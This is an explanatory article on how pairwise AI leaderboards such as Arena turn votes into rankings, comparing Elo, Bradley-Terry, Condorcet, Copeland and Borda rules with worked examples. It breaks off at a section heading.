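# How the aggregation rule decides which AI model wins a pairwise leaderboard

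## What is a pairwise leaderboard, and how does it name a winner today?

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models by comparing their answers two at a time. A person, or sometimes another AI model, sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. The operator collects many of these votes and uses a mathematical rule to turn them into a ranked list. The method suits requests that have no answer key, such as writing a short story or giving advice on a difficult email. Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for these requests because they consist of fixed questions with known correct answers.

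Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the best-known of these leaderboards in spring 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena, turned it into a company, and now call it Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes on about 50 models by January 2024. Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models in its main ranking, Text Arena, as of 22 November 2026.

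Other operators use the same design. Copilot Arena compares coding assistants, and Design Arena compares websites and other visual work. Pax Historia's *Pax Arena Methodology* describes blind comparisons inside a game with AI-generated content. Arena also runs rankings that do not rely on votes alone. One of these, the Alignment Index, scores models on failures such as unauthorised actions while they carry out tasks for users. It launched on 8 October 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

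*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites cases of consumers, investors and technology companies relying on arena rankings to judge how good a model is. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, passes on Design Arena's ratings, ranks and win rates, as documented in OpenRouter's *DABenchmarkEntry*. When the French laboratory Mistral released a new coding model, the programmer Simon Willison picked out its joint first place on Copilot Arena as the impressive result. The company Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses and AI laboratories, according to its *FAQ*, so some of the laboratories it ranks can also be its customers. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

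### One battle, from prompt to vote

Suppose someone asks Arena for five suggestions on how to write software with fewer bugs. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reproduces this real prompt from the site's early data. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. In the interface that Chiang and colleagues described, a user who could not choose could click "tie" or "both are bad" instead. The names appear only after the vote, and Arena does not count votes cast after the user has seen them. It then draws a new pair, even if the user stays in the same chat. Each such comparison is called a *battle*.

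Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. In July 2025 it tightened two filters. One caps the votes on each of the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The other discards conversations in which the user tries to identify the model, and these account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

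Arena added a second source of battles in 2026. Many visitors use the site to chat with a single model, and since March it has turned a tenth of those sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. These votes have counted towards the ranking since 12 May. Arena found that users in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. The ranking calculation now estimates both biases and separates them from the models' scores.

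A pairwise leaderboard needs a rule for ties. In 2023 LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model, and gave no separate rule for "both are bad" votes. If those votes count as ordinary ties, two useless answers affect the ranking exactly as two excellent ones do. A win likewise shows only which answer was better, not whether either was good enough.

Ties are common enough for this to matter. Arena publishes a version of its text ranking without ties, and the vote counts in that version are about a quarter lower than in the overall table of November 2026. Removing ties changes the order near the top only slightly. Judging by the vote counts, the same eight models hold the first eight places in both versions, and the model in eleventh place overall rises to ninth without ties.

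### From votes to head-to-head rates

In a small example of leaderboard data, five voters compare three models, A, B and C. Each voter sees every pair once, which makes 15 battles. Three voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | Votes | Head-to-head rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 | A wins 60% | A by 20 points |
| A against C | 3 to 2 | A wins 60% | A by 20 points |
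| B against C | 5 to 0 | B wins 100% | B by 100 points |

A model's *head-to-head rate* against another model is the share of their battles that it wins. The *margin* is the gap between the two models' rates, in percentage points. If one of A's three supporters had instead voted for a tie between A and B, each model would have received half a vote, making the count 2.5 to 2.5 and the margin zero.

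A beats each of its rivals by a majority, but B wins seven of its ten battles and A wins only six, because A beats both rivals narrowly and B beats one unanimously. A is the best model if "best" means beating every other model, and B is the best if it means winning most often. Both answers fit the table, and more votes in the same proportions would not settle the matter. The answers rely on different *winner concepts*, or definitions of the best model. Every ranking rule has a winner concept built into it, whether or not its designers chose it deliberately.

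An Arena voter judges a handful of pairs at most, so no voter's full order of preference is known. The 427 models in Text Arena form 90,951 pairs, and nine million votes average about 100 per pair, but they are spread very unevenly. Arena stops collecting votes for models it has retired, so many old models have never been compared with the new ones. Chiang and colleagues estimate the full table of head-to-head win rates, which they call the win matrix, but Arena's public ranking is based on a single score for each model.

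### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

The launch post in Arena's archive, dated 3 May 2023, promised "Elo ratings", after the system that chess federations use. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two players' ratings gives each one's expected chance of winning. After each game, the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise. A setting called K controls the size of these changes. Because ratings are updated game by game, recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline.

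This method made less sense for AI models. LMSYS saw the ratings swing considerably under it, and for a time dealt with the problem by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and recalculating the ratings for each. A news article on a later study, University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), reports that Elo rankings also depended heavily on how users had configured the system. The problem doesn't fade as votes accumulate. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out that a score updated this way never converges. They consider this both a drawback and a benefit, because the score can also follow a change in the data.

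In December 2023 LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that fits one rating per model to all the battles at once, so the order of the battles has no effect. LMSYS said it did not need to update ratings step by step because it had a record of every battle and because most models stay the same after release. The second reason fails when a company changes a model but keeps its name, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Rated separately, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June successor 1152.

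The switch to Bradley-Terry left the average ratings very similar and the rankings almost the same, but it made the scores more stable and improved the estimate of their uncertainty. Chiang and colleagues likewise justify the change by its benefits for statistical estimation. They do not argue that Bradley-Terry offers a better definition of the best model.

The word "Elo" stayed in use after Arena switched to Bradley-Terry scores. Arena still multiplies these scores by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they fall in the range familiar from chess, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". The post in which LMSYS announced the switch listed the new scores under the heading "Arena Elo Rating". A reader who sees "Elo" on a leaderboard therefore cannot tell whether it means *online Elo*, the method that updates ratings after each battle, or the *Elo scale*, a unit of measurement that also works for Bradley-Terry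 scores. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. The 7-point lead that first place held over second in Text Arena on 22 November 2026 means an expected head-to-head rate of only 51%.

### How Arena assigns ranks now

Arena still fits a Bradley-Terry model, with extra terms to account for an answer's style. Its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), normally gives every public model the same chance of appearing in a battle, but lets Arena show new and leading models more often. Arena has to deal with this uneven sampling before it fits the model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard.

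To offset the imbalance, Arena gives each battle less weight the more often that kind of battle occurs. If A had met B 1,000 times and C only 100 times, each vote between A and C would count ten times as much as a vote between A and B. The result approximates what a *balanced schedule*, in which every pair meets equally often, would have produced. Arena writes that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling. That is fair if the balanced schedule is the right target, but weighting can't supply votes between two models that have never met. The scores also become less certain where a few votes carry a lot of weight, as Arena acknowledged when it introduced an improved version of the correction in July 2025.

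Arena expresses that uncertainty as a confidence interval around each score, and the intervals of neighbouring models often overlap. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) write in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that Arena displays a tie when intervals overlap, but Hays and colleagues (2026) write that it allows no ties in rank.

Under the original rule, which Chiang and colleagues set out, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena replaced that rule in "LMArena's Ranking Method", a post published on 14 November 2025. Arena explains that every model now gets its own rank from its score alone, however small the gap, and Hays and colleagues describe the same rule. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking for software and IT prompts listed a sole leader that was one point ahead (Arena, 2026).

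The overlap now appears in a separate column, the rank spread, which gives the best and the worst rank that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own.
- The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own.

In Arena's November 2026 table, the leader, a Google model, scored 1526 ± 10, an interval of 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval lay entirely above that range, so the leader's best possible rank was 1. Two other models, one from Google and one from Meta, had intervals that reached above 1516, so its worst possible rank was 3.

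Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a looser test than whether their intervals overlap. In the same table, the second model's interval was 1517 to 1527 and the fourth's was 1501 to 1513, so the intervals did not overlap. But their rank spreads were 1 to 3 and 3 to 10. Either model could be third, so they are tied by Arena's wording.

Arena calculates the best rank in the spread with the same formula it once used for the rank it displayed. Three models in the November table have a best rank of 1, so they would have shared first place under the old rule. The Google model now holds first place alone because it has the highest score.

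## How do five rules pick a winner from the same votes?

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five voters as the example above, but with different letters for the models. Two voters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, and three rank them C, A, B. These letters apply from here on, so C is the model that narrowly beats both rivals and A is the model that wins most often.

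| Pair | Votes | Head-to-head rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 to 0 | A wins 100% |
| C against A | 3 to 2 | C wins 60% |
| C against B | 3 to 2 | C wins 60% |

Five rules give these results from the 15 votes:

| Rule | What counts | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | Beating every rival | No | No | Yes | C |
| Copeland | Number of rivals beaten | 1 | 0 | 2 | C |
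| Borda | Number of votes won | 7 | 2 | 6 | A |
| Bradley-Terry | Fitted strength, on the Elo scale with an average of 1000 | 1107 | 839 | 1054 | A |
| Online Elo | Running rating | Varies | Varies | Varies | A or C, depending on the order of the battles |

### Condorcet and Copeland

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century founder of voting theory, held that a candidate who beats every other candidate one against one should win. On a leaderboard, a *Condorcet winner* is a model that beats every other model in a majority of their battles. C is the Condorcet winner here because it beats both A and B, with three of five votes each time. A's unanimous win over B makes no difference, because A lost to C.

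In this example, three of the five voters rank C first, so it would also win an ordinary election in which each voter names one favourite. A Condorcet winner may have less first-choice support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which the Condorcet winner is the first choice of only six voters, while two rivals are the first choice of seven and eight. It still beats the other three candidates one-on-one, by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7.

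Some sets of votes have no Condorcet winner, and when there is one, Condorcet's definition does not rank the other models. Copeland's rule, which Ramon Llull described in 1299, gives each model one point for every rival it beats by a majority and half a point for every tie, so C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0. A Condorcet winner always comes first under Copeland's rule because it earns every available point and each rival misses at least one. Voting theorists call any rule with this guarantee *Condorcet consistent*.

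Copeland's rule gives a model the same point for winning 51% of its battles against a rival as for winning all of them, and models often end up with equal scores. The rule also needs a result for every pair of models. Lanctot and colleagues point out that classic voting methods typically assume complete data, whereas many pairs of models in Text Arena have never been compared.

### Borda

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda thought the size of each win should count. Under his rule, every voter gives points by position. With three models, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. A wins with 7 points, from two first places and three second places. C gets 6 from three first places and two last places, and B gets 2 from two second places.

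A leaderboard can use Borda's rule without asking anyone for a full ranking. A voter gives a model one point for each rival ranked below it, so a model's Borda points equal the votes it wins across all pairs. A wins five votes against B and two against C, for a total of seven. Dividing each model's total by the five voters gives the sum of its head-to-head win rates, which is 1.4 for A, 1.2 for C and 0.4 for B. Dividing that sum by the two rivals gives average win rates of 70%, 60% and 20%. This version of the *Borda score* gives each rival equal weight even if some pairs have met far more often than others.

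Whether A wins depends on how much a second place is worth. If a first place is worth one point and a second place is worth some fraction s of a point, C has 3 points and A has 2 + 3s, so A leads C when s is more than 1/3. Borda sets s at 1/2, so A wins. An ordinary election counts only first places, which makes s zero, so C wins.

### Bradley-Terry

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is now the usual framework for language model leaderboards, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026).

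The method gives each model a positive number, its strength. If a, b and c are the strengths of A, B and C, the probability that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

A model with twice its rival's strength therefore has 2 to 1 odds of winning, or a win rate of about 67%. Odds multiply along a chain, so if one model beats a second at 3 to 1 and the second beats a third at 2 to 1, the formula implies that the first beats the third at 6 to 1. To convert strengths to the Elo scale, an operator takes the base-10 logarithm, multiplies it by 400 and adds a constant.

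The strengths have to come from the votes. The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. Each vote contributes the probability of its own result, and the likelihood L is the product of all 15:

L = [a/(a+b)]⁵ × [a/(a+c)]² × [c/(a+c)]³ × [c/(b+c)]³ × [b/(b+c)]²

Collecting the terms gives a shorter expression:

L = a⁷ b² c⁶ / [(a+b)⁵ (a+c)⁵ (b+c)⁵]

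The exponents 7, 2 and 6 on the top line are the votes that each model won. To find the maximum, one takes the logarithm of L and looks for the point at which a small change in any strength no longer improves it. That gives one condition for each model:

- For A: 5a/(a+b) + 5a/(a+c) = 7
- For B: 5b/(a+b) + 5b/(b+c) = 2
- For C: 5c/(a+c) + 5c/(b+c) = 6

The left side of each equation is the number of wins the formula predicts for a model, and the right side is the number it actually had. Hamilton and colleagues call this equality the retrodictive criterion. They cite an appealing defence of it, that a team's results alone can't show it should have won more games than it did. They add that this defence doesn't account for the bias that can come from a limited number of games.

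Only the ratios between strengths matter, so b can be set to 1. The solution is then a ≈ 4.692 and c ≈ 3.458, which puts A about 53 points above C on the Elo scale and about 269 above B. The predicted win rates look like this:

| Pair | Rate in the votes | Rate predicted by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 100% | 82.4% |
| A against C | 40% | 57.6% |
| C against B | 60% | 77.6% |

Every Bradley-Terry prediction is off by 17.6 points. The formula predicts too few wins for A against B and too many against C, but these errors cancel, so A's predicted total matches its actual seven wins. A ranks first and is predicted to beat C, although C won that pair. On a balanced schedule, Bradley-Terry always ranks models in the same order as Borda because only total wins affect the order.

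The fit favours A only slightly. If A and C exchanged strengths, the denominator of the short expression for L would stay the same and the numerator would be multiplied by 3.458/4.692, so the 15 votes would be about 74% as probable as under the best fit.

More votes in the same proportions would not correct the prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that a fit to all the data converges on the true strengths when such strengths exist. None exist for this table, since no values of a, b and c give rates of 100%, 40% and 60%. With 15 million votes in these proportions, the fit would still put A 53 points ahead, with a tiny margin of error. LMSYS notes that confidence intervals for the scores work in large samples even when the win rates do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, provided the variance is estimated suitably. These intervals show how precisely the operator has estimated the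 scores, but not whether the top-scoring model would win a majority against the model in second place.

An unbeaten model causes a different problem. If C had won all ten of its battles, raising c would always make the votes more probable, so the fit would have no finite answer. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for a finite answer: however the models are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. A's 5 to 0 record against B doesn't violate this condition, because B has beaten C and C has beaten A.

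The method's great practical advantage is that it can give comparable scores to two models that have never been compared directly, if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Copeland and Borda have no result to count for that pair.

Lanctot and colleagues also find that A comes first, but they call the rule "Elo". Their algorithm fits all the results at once, so the rule they test is Bradley-Terry. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023), uses the same name. In its example, three AI agents compete in an imaginary pentathlon, and each of the five events acts as a voter. C beats both rivals by 3 to 2, yet A and C receive equal "Elo" ratings because each wins six comparisons. In the five-voter example, by contrast, A has one more win than C and takes the lead.

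### Online Elo

Online Elo starts every model at the same rating and changes two ratings after each battle. Before A meets B, their current ratings R(A) and R(B) give A's expected score E:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

After the battle, A's rating changes according to its actual score S:

new R(A) = R(A) + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the conventional chess values of K as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

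The formula for E is the Bradley-Terry formula written in Elo points. Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show that each update moves the strengths slightly towards values that would have made the latest result more probable. Arena explains that updating after each game is practical in chess because players around the world can get new ratings without anyone recalculating the whole history.

Two battles are enough to show that order matters under online Elo. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. The winner of the first battle had an expected score of 0.5, so it gains 16 points and leads by 1016 to 984. The other model then has an expected score of about 0.454 in the second battle. By winning, it gains 32 × 0.546, or about 17.5 points, and finishes ahead by about 1001.5 to 998.5. Online Elo puts the model that won last ahead, even though the two have identical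 records and Bradley-Terry would give them equal scores.

The same effect can change the winner among A, B and C. In the next table, K is 32, all three models start at 1000, and each voter judges A against B, then A against C, then B against C. Only the order of the voters differs.

| Order of voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two who prefer A, then the three who prefer C | 1036 | 920 | 1043 |
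| The three who prefer C, then the two who prefer A | 1057 | 939 | 1003 |

Lanctot and colleagues print the online Elo formula, with K = 32, in an appendix. Under that formula, whichever of A and C has its supporters vote last finishes first. Their result that "Elo" puts A ahead of the Condorcet winner therefore holds for the Bradley-Terry fit they calculated, but not for every run of the online formula.

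A much smaller K removes the problem in this example. With K = 1, the ratings hardly move, every expected score stays close to 0.5, and each win is worth about half a point. Whatever the order of the votes, A finishes near 1002, C near 1001 and B near 997, so A wins, as it does under Borda. But the ratings are then much too close together to predict the win rates, and a newly added strong model would need a great many battles to reach its proper place.

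Boubdir and colleagues tested the effect of order on a larger scale. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, then reshuffled the results into as many as 10,000 orders. If one model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. If the models were almost equal, their ratings from a single order kept crossing, and a higher K made the final ranking less reliable. Averaging over at least 100 orders usually stabilised the ranking. In one test with three models, however, an average over 100 orders with K = 1 left a model 19 points behind a rival that it was set to beat 51% of the time. With K = 16, it was 8 points ahead. A 51% favourite can lose more than half of 1,000 simulated battles by chance, so the votes themselves may partly explain such a reversal.

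Real comparisons show the same sensitivity to order. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a Chatbot Arena demonstration in which replaying the battles in reverse substantially changed the models' ratings. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) tested K values of 3 and 5 with up to 1,000 reshuffles and found that the ranks of two models could remain unstable even as the number of reshuffles grew. Small values of K therefore don't guarantee a stable order when models are close.

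How much this matters depends on the gaps between models. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for humorous writing, reshuffled 10,800 matches and found that the standard deviation of a model's final rating was about 30 points on average and 37.5 at most. *HumorRank* calls this small because its models' ratings span more than 200 points. That is reasonable for telling the top models from the bottom ones, but Text Arena's first and second models were only 7 points apart in November 2026, so a single run of online Elo with this much variation could not separate them.

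Online Elo ratings depend on the order in which comparisons are processed, and operators have dealt with this in different ways. HumorRank averages its ratings over many orders, as LMSYS once did with 1,000 shuffles. Arena later concluded that the confidence intervals from those shuffles were too wide because they reflected the instability of online Elo itself. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports Elo ratings and adds Bradley-Terry scores because these don't depend on the order of updates. *SciArena* (2025), which compares models on questions about scientific literature, also warns that online Elo is sensitive to order.

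*When Elo Lies* (2026) examines a related case, in which models receive ratings for solving problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. It recommends fixing the order of submissions, since a different order can change a model's rating drastically. Fixing the order makes results reproducible but doesn't justify choosing that order over another. The choice of contests and the randomness of the models' answers also affected the ratings in the study.

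### Should C or A come first?

The simplest argument for C is that three of the five voters prefer it to A, so a majority could object if a leaderboard named A the best model. Naming C would not raise the same objection, because no majority prefers any other model to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this stability as a common reason for electing a Condorcet winner.

Another argument for C is that the order C, A, B contradicts four of the 15 votes (two for A over C and two for B over C), while the Bradley-Terry order A, C, B contradicts five. Lanctot and colleagues (2025) define the best ranking as the one that contradicts the fewest votes, and on that definition they treat A's first place as a failure of "Elo".

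A third point in C's favour is that, without B, every rule except online Elo puts C first. The only votes left would be C's 3 to 2 win over A, which would put C about 70 points ahead under Bradley-Terry. A overtakes C only because the voters also compared both models with B, which nobody ranks first.

A's supporters see those comparisons as useful evidence. All five voters prefer A to B, but only three prefer C to B. If each model has a single underlying quality and the votes are noisy measurements of it, A's much better record against B is a reason to think that A is better than C. The five direct votes between A and C are weak evidence by comparison, because one voter could reverse the result. If one of C's supporters switched to the ranking A, B, C, then C would lose to both rivals instead of beating both, while A would stay first under Borda, with 8 points instead of 7.

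This argument is good when votes are few but weakens as they accumulate, because a result of 3,000 votes to 2,000 can't plausibly be an accident of sampling. Such a result shows that most voters prefer C to A, and a model of quality that predicts the opposite must be missing something. Perhaps C is better at a kind of request that matters to most voters and worse at another. The size of a win also doesn't measure how strongly each voter feels. All five voters may think A only slightly better than B, while C's three supporters may find A useless.

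Another defence of A, which does not rely on noise, starts from the mathematician Donald Saari's argument that perfectly balanced groups of votes should cancel out. If one voter ranks three models X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, each model is first once, second once and last once. Saari concludes that these three votes give no reason to prefer any model over the others.

The encyclopedia applies this idea to an example with 81 voters that Condorcet published in 1785. X is the Condorcet winner, beating Y by 41 to 40 and Z by 60 to 21, but Y wins under Borda by 109 points to 101. Removing the balanced groups, which contain 33 voters, leaves 28 who rank Y first and 20 who rank X first. All 48 rank Z last, so Y now looks like the obvious choice. Condorcet instead concluded from the same votes that no system that gives points for positions can elect X unless a second place earns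 more than a first.

Saari's reasoning also applies to A and C. Adding two voters who rank the models A, C, B and two who rank them B, C, A to the original five leaves every margin unchanged, because the two rankings are exact opposites. Six of the nine voters now form two balanced trios. Without those six, two voters rank the models A, C, B and one ranks them C, A, B, so A has a majority over both rivals.

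A supporter of Condorcet can accept the added voters, since they change no margin, but has good reason to reject the removal of the trios. Two of the three voters in each trio prefer C to A, so removing two trios lowers C's margin over A by two votes, and C had won by only one. The trios are balanced in how often each model holds each position, but not in how voters choose between A and C. According to the encyclopedia, the mathematicians Balinski and Laraki proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule can always ignore balanced groups of this kind.

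Borda also works better when an operator combines votes from separate groups. Suppose six English-speaking voters form two balanced trios, so that X, Y and Z tie under Copeland. Among three Chinese-speaking voters, one ranks X, Y, Z and two rank Y, X, Z, so Y wins. Y therefore wins or ties for first in both groups, but X wins the combined vote under Copeland because it beats each rival by 5 to 4. Borda puts Y first, with 11 points to X's 10. Lanctot and colleagues (2023) note that no deterministic rule can guarantee both Condorcet consistency and agreement between groups and their combined total. With four or more candidates, some voters can also get a result they prefer under Condorcet-consistent rules by not voting.

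Borda's rule can rank the Condorcet winner near the bottom, which Condorcet's supporters find just as hard to accept. The mathematician Peter Fishburn proved that, for any number of candidates above two, some set of votes puts the Condorcet winner second to last or lower under every rule that awards points by position. On a leaderboard with 427 models, 425 could in principle rank above a model that beats all of them. The theorem shows only that such votes are possible and doesn't establish how often they occur.

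The encyclopedia calls the dispute between Condorcet and Borda unsettled. Lanctot and colleagues (2025) leave the choice to the evaluator, although they designed their method to rank Condorcet winners first. They recommend a different version to evaluators who care more about win rates, which ranks A first.

For people choosing a model from a leaderboard, the answer depends partly on which models are available to them. A's average win rate of 70% is the chance that a randomly chosen voter prefers A to a randomly chosen rival. That is useful to a company that must commit to one model before it knows what the alternatives will be. Someone who can choose any of the three has little use for A's record against B once there are enough direct votes between A and C. Most of those votes went to C.

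## Why does Bradley-Terry follow the average win rate, and when does the schedule change its winner?

Bradley-Terry puts A ahead of C in the five-voter example because the likelihood depends only on the schedule and each model's total wins. Any other 15 votes with the same schedule and totals would produce the same scores.

We can construct such a set by reversing three votes: one for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Each model loses one win and gains another, so the win totals stay at 7 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C.

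| Pair | Original votes | After the reversal | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | A wins 82.4% |
| A against C | 2 to 3 | 3 to 2 | A wins 57.6% |
| C against B | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | C wins 77.6% |

C is the Condorcet winner in the original votes, and A is after the reversal. Bradley-Terry ranks A first in both cases. Its predictions are within 2.4 points of the win rates after the reversal but miss every original win rate by 17.6 points. The scores alone are not enough to tell which set of votes produced them.

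Only Bradley-Terry has this property. Hamilton and colleagues credit Bühlmann and Huber with deriving the model from it in 1963. If the win totals contain all the information the votes give about strength, the win probabilities must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact in terms of entropy. Among all the tables of win rates that give each model its actual total, Bradley-Terry's has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that its rates are as close to 50% as the totals allow. That is a sensible guess for someone who knows only the totals, but a leaderboard operator also knows the head-to-head rates.

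### The proof

On a balanced schedule, Bradley-Terry and Borda always rank the models in the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) for a related problem, training a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. Hays and colleagues restate the theorem for AI leaderboards and give a full proof. Rearranging the argument slightly makes it very short.

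Suppose every pair of models meets s times. Let W(i) be the number of battles that model i wins, and let R(i) be the natural logarithm of its strength. The predicted probability that i beats j is then:

σ(R(i) − R(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x increases.

1. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to R(i) is the number of battles that i won minus the number that the formula predicts. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the two numbers are equal: W(i) = s × the sum of σ(R(i) − R(j)) over all rivals j.
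2. Let each model also play s imaginary battles against itself and win half of them. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this adds s/2 to both sides of the equation and leaves it true.
3. The sum now runs over all the models, including i itself, so it is the same function for everyone. Call it F(x) = s × the sum of σ(x − R(j)) over all models j. Every model satisfies F(R(i)) = W(i) + s/2.
4. F rises as x rises. A model with more wins must therefore have a higher score, and two models with equal wins must have equal scores.

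All the models have played the same number of battles, so the one with the most wins also has the highest average win rate and Borda score. In the five-voter example, F is each model's number of wins plus 2.5, which gives 9.5 for A, 8.5 for C and 4.5 for B.

The proof does not require the votes to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates no matter how badly the formula fits.

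An unbeaten model has no finite score when the fit has no penalty. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding the same penalty on large scores for every option. The penalty adds a multiple of x to F, so F still rises with x and the theorem still holds.

They also ran a simulation in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half of the people and nothing to the rest. Option 1 therefore has the highest average value, but its average win rate is only about 55%, while an option just below 0.8 wins about 90% of the time. The fitted scores closely followed the win rate, not the average value.

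The theorem covers the plain Bradley-Terry model, without the terms that Arena adds for answer style and for biases in some battles. With these terms, each model's predicted wins still add up to its actual wins, but the predictions also depend on how the answers were written and where they appeared. Two models with equal totals can then receive different scores. If one of them won many battles partly because voters like its style, its score is lower because the style term accounts for some of those wins. Arena's ranking is therefore closer to an average win rate adjusted for style than to the plain average.

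### When the rules agree

If the votes do follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the strongest model beats every rival by a majority and also has the highest average win rate. It wins under Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and Bradley-Terry alike. Hamilton and colleagues give a test that needs only three models at a time. The chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in three separate battles, must equal the chance of the reverse, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. For the original five voters the two products are:

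- 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- 0.4 × 0.6 × 0 = 0

No leaderboard is likely to pass this test exactly. Fang and colleagues point out that a table of n models has n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, which Bradley-Terry describes with n − 1 numbers. For the 427 models in Text Arena, it describes 90,951 rates with 426 numbers.

The rules can agree under a much weaker condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If one model beats a second at least half the time, and the second beats a third at least half the time, then the first model's win rate against the third must be at least as high as both of those win rates. Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, as do many other formulas that calculate win rates from the difference between two scores.

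Under this condition, a Condorcet winner must also be the Borda winner. Let M be the Condorcet winner, J one of its rivals and K any other model. If J beats K, then by the condition M beats K at least as often as J does. If J does not beat K, then J's win rate against K is at most 50%, while M's is above 50%. Either way, M does at least as well as J against K. M also beats J, so M's win rates add up to more than J's.

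The five-voter example violates the condition in one place. C beats A with 60% of the votes and A beats B with 100%, so C would have to beat B with 100% as well, but it gets only 60%.

Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than necessary. It requires C to win all of its battles against B, but C's average passes A's once C wins more than 80% of them. If one of the two voters who rank the models A, B, C moved C up to second place, C would beat B 4 to 1. A and C would then have seven wins each, and Bradley-Terry would give them the same score.

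AI models can break the condition even when voters are careful and consistent. For example, A and B may have similar habits, but A does everything slightly better, so voters almost always prefer A to B. C writes in a different style that splits opinion, and it wins 60% of its battles against each of them. Fang and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether the condition always holds, and that statistical tests can check it.

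### How far apart the two winners can be

A has a higher Borda score than C when it outperforms C against third models by more than it loses to C in their direct battles. In the five-voter example, A does 40 points better than C against B and loses to C by 20, so its win rates add up to 20 points more than C's.

With three models, the battles between any two of them make up half of each one's record, but with 427 models they are one pairing out of 426. Suppose C beats A by two points, 51% to 49%. A still finishes ahead if its win rate against the other 425 models is on average 0.005 points higher than C's. If C beat A by 16 points, A would need an average advantage of less than 0.04 points.

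Margins near the top of Arena are no larger than that. Hays and colleagues found in 2026 that the first-place model was expected to beat the 20th-place model 58% of the time, a margin of 16 points. On a balanced schedule, the direct votes between two leading models therefore have almost no effect on which of them ranks higher.

The disagreement has a limit, because neither Borda nor Bradley-Terry on a balanced schedule can put a model first if it loses to every rival. Such a model has a win rate below 50% in each pairing, so its average is below 50% too. The average over all the models is exactly 50%, because every battle produces one win and one loss, so some other model must have a higher average. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always has an average above 50% and can't come last.

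This guarantee is weak. Among 427 models, one model could lose to each of 425 rivals by 501 votes to 499 and beat the remaining one by 1,000 to 0. If all the other pairs tied, it would have the best average win rate on the leaderboard, at just over 50%. Copeland's rule would give it one point out of 426. Averaging allows this result, though real votes won't look like this.

### Changing the schedule

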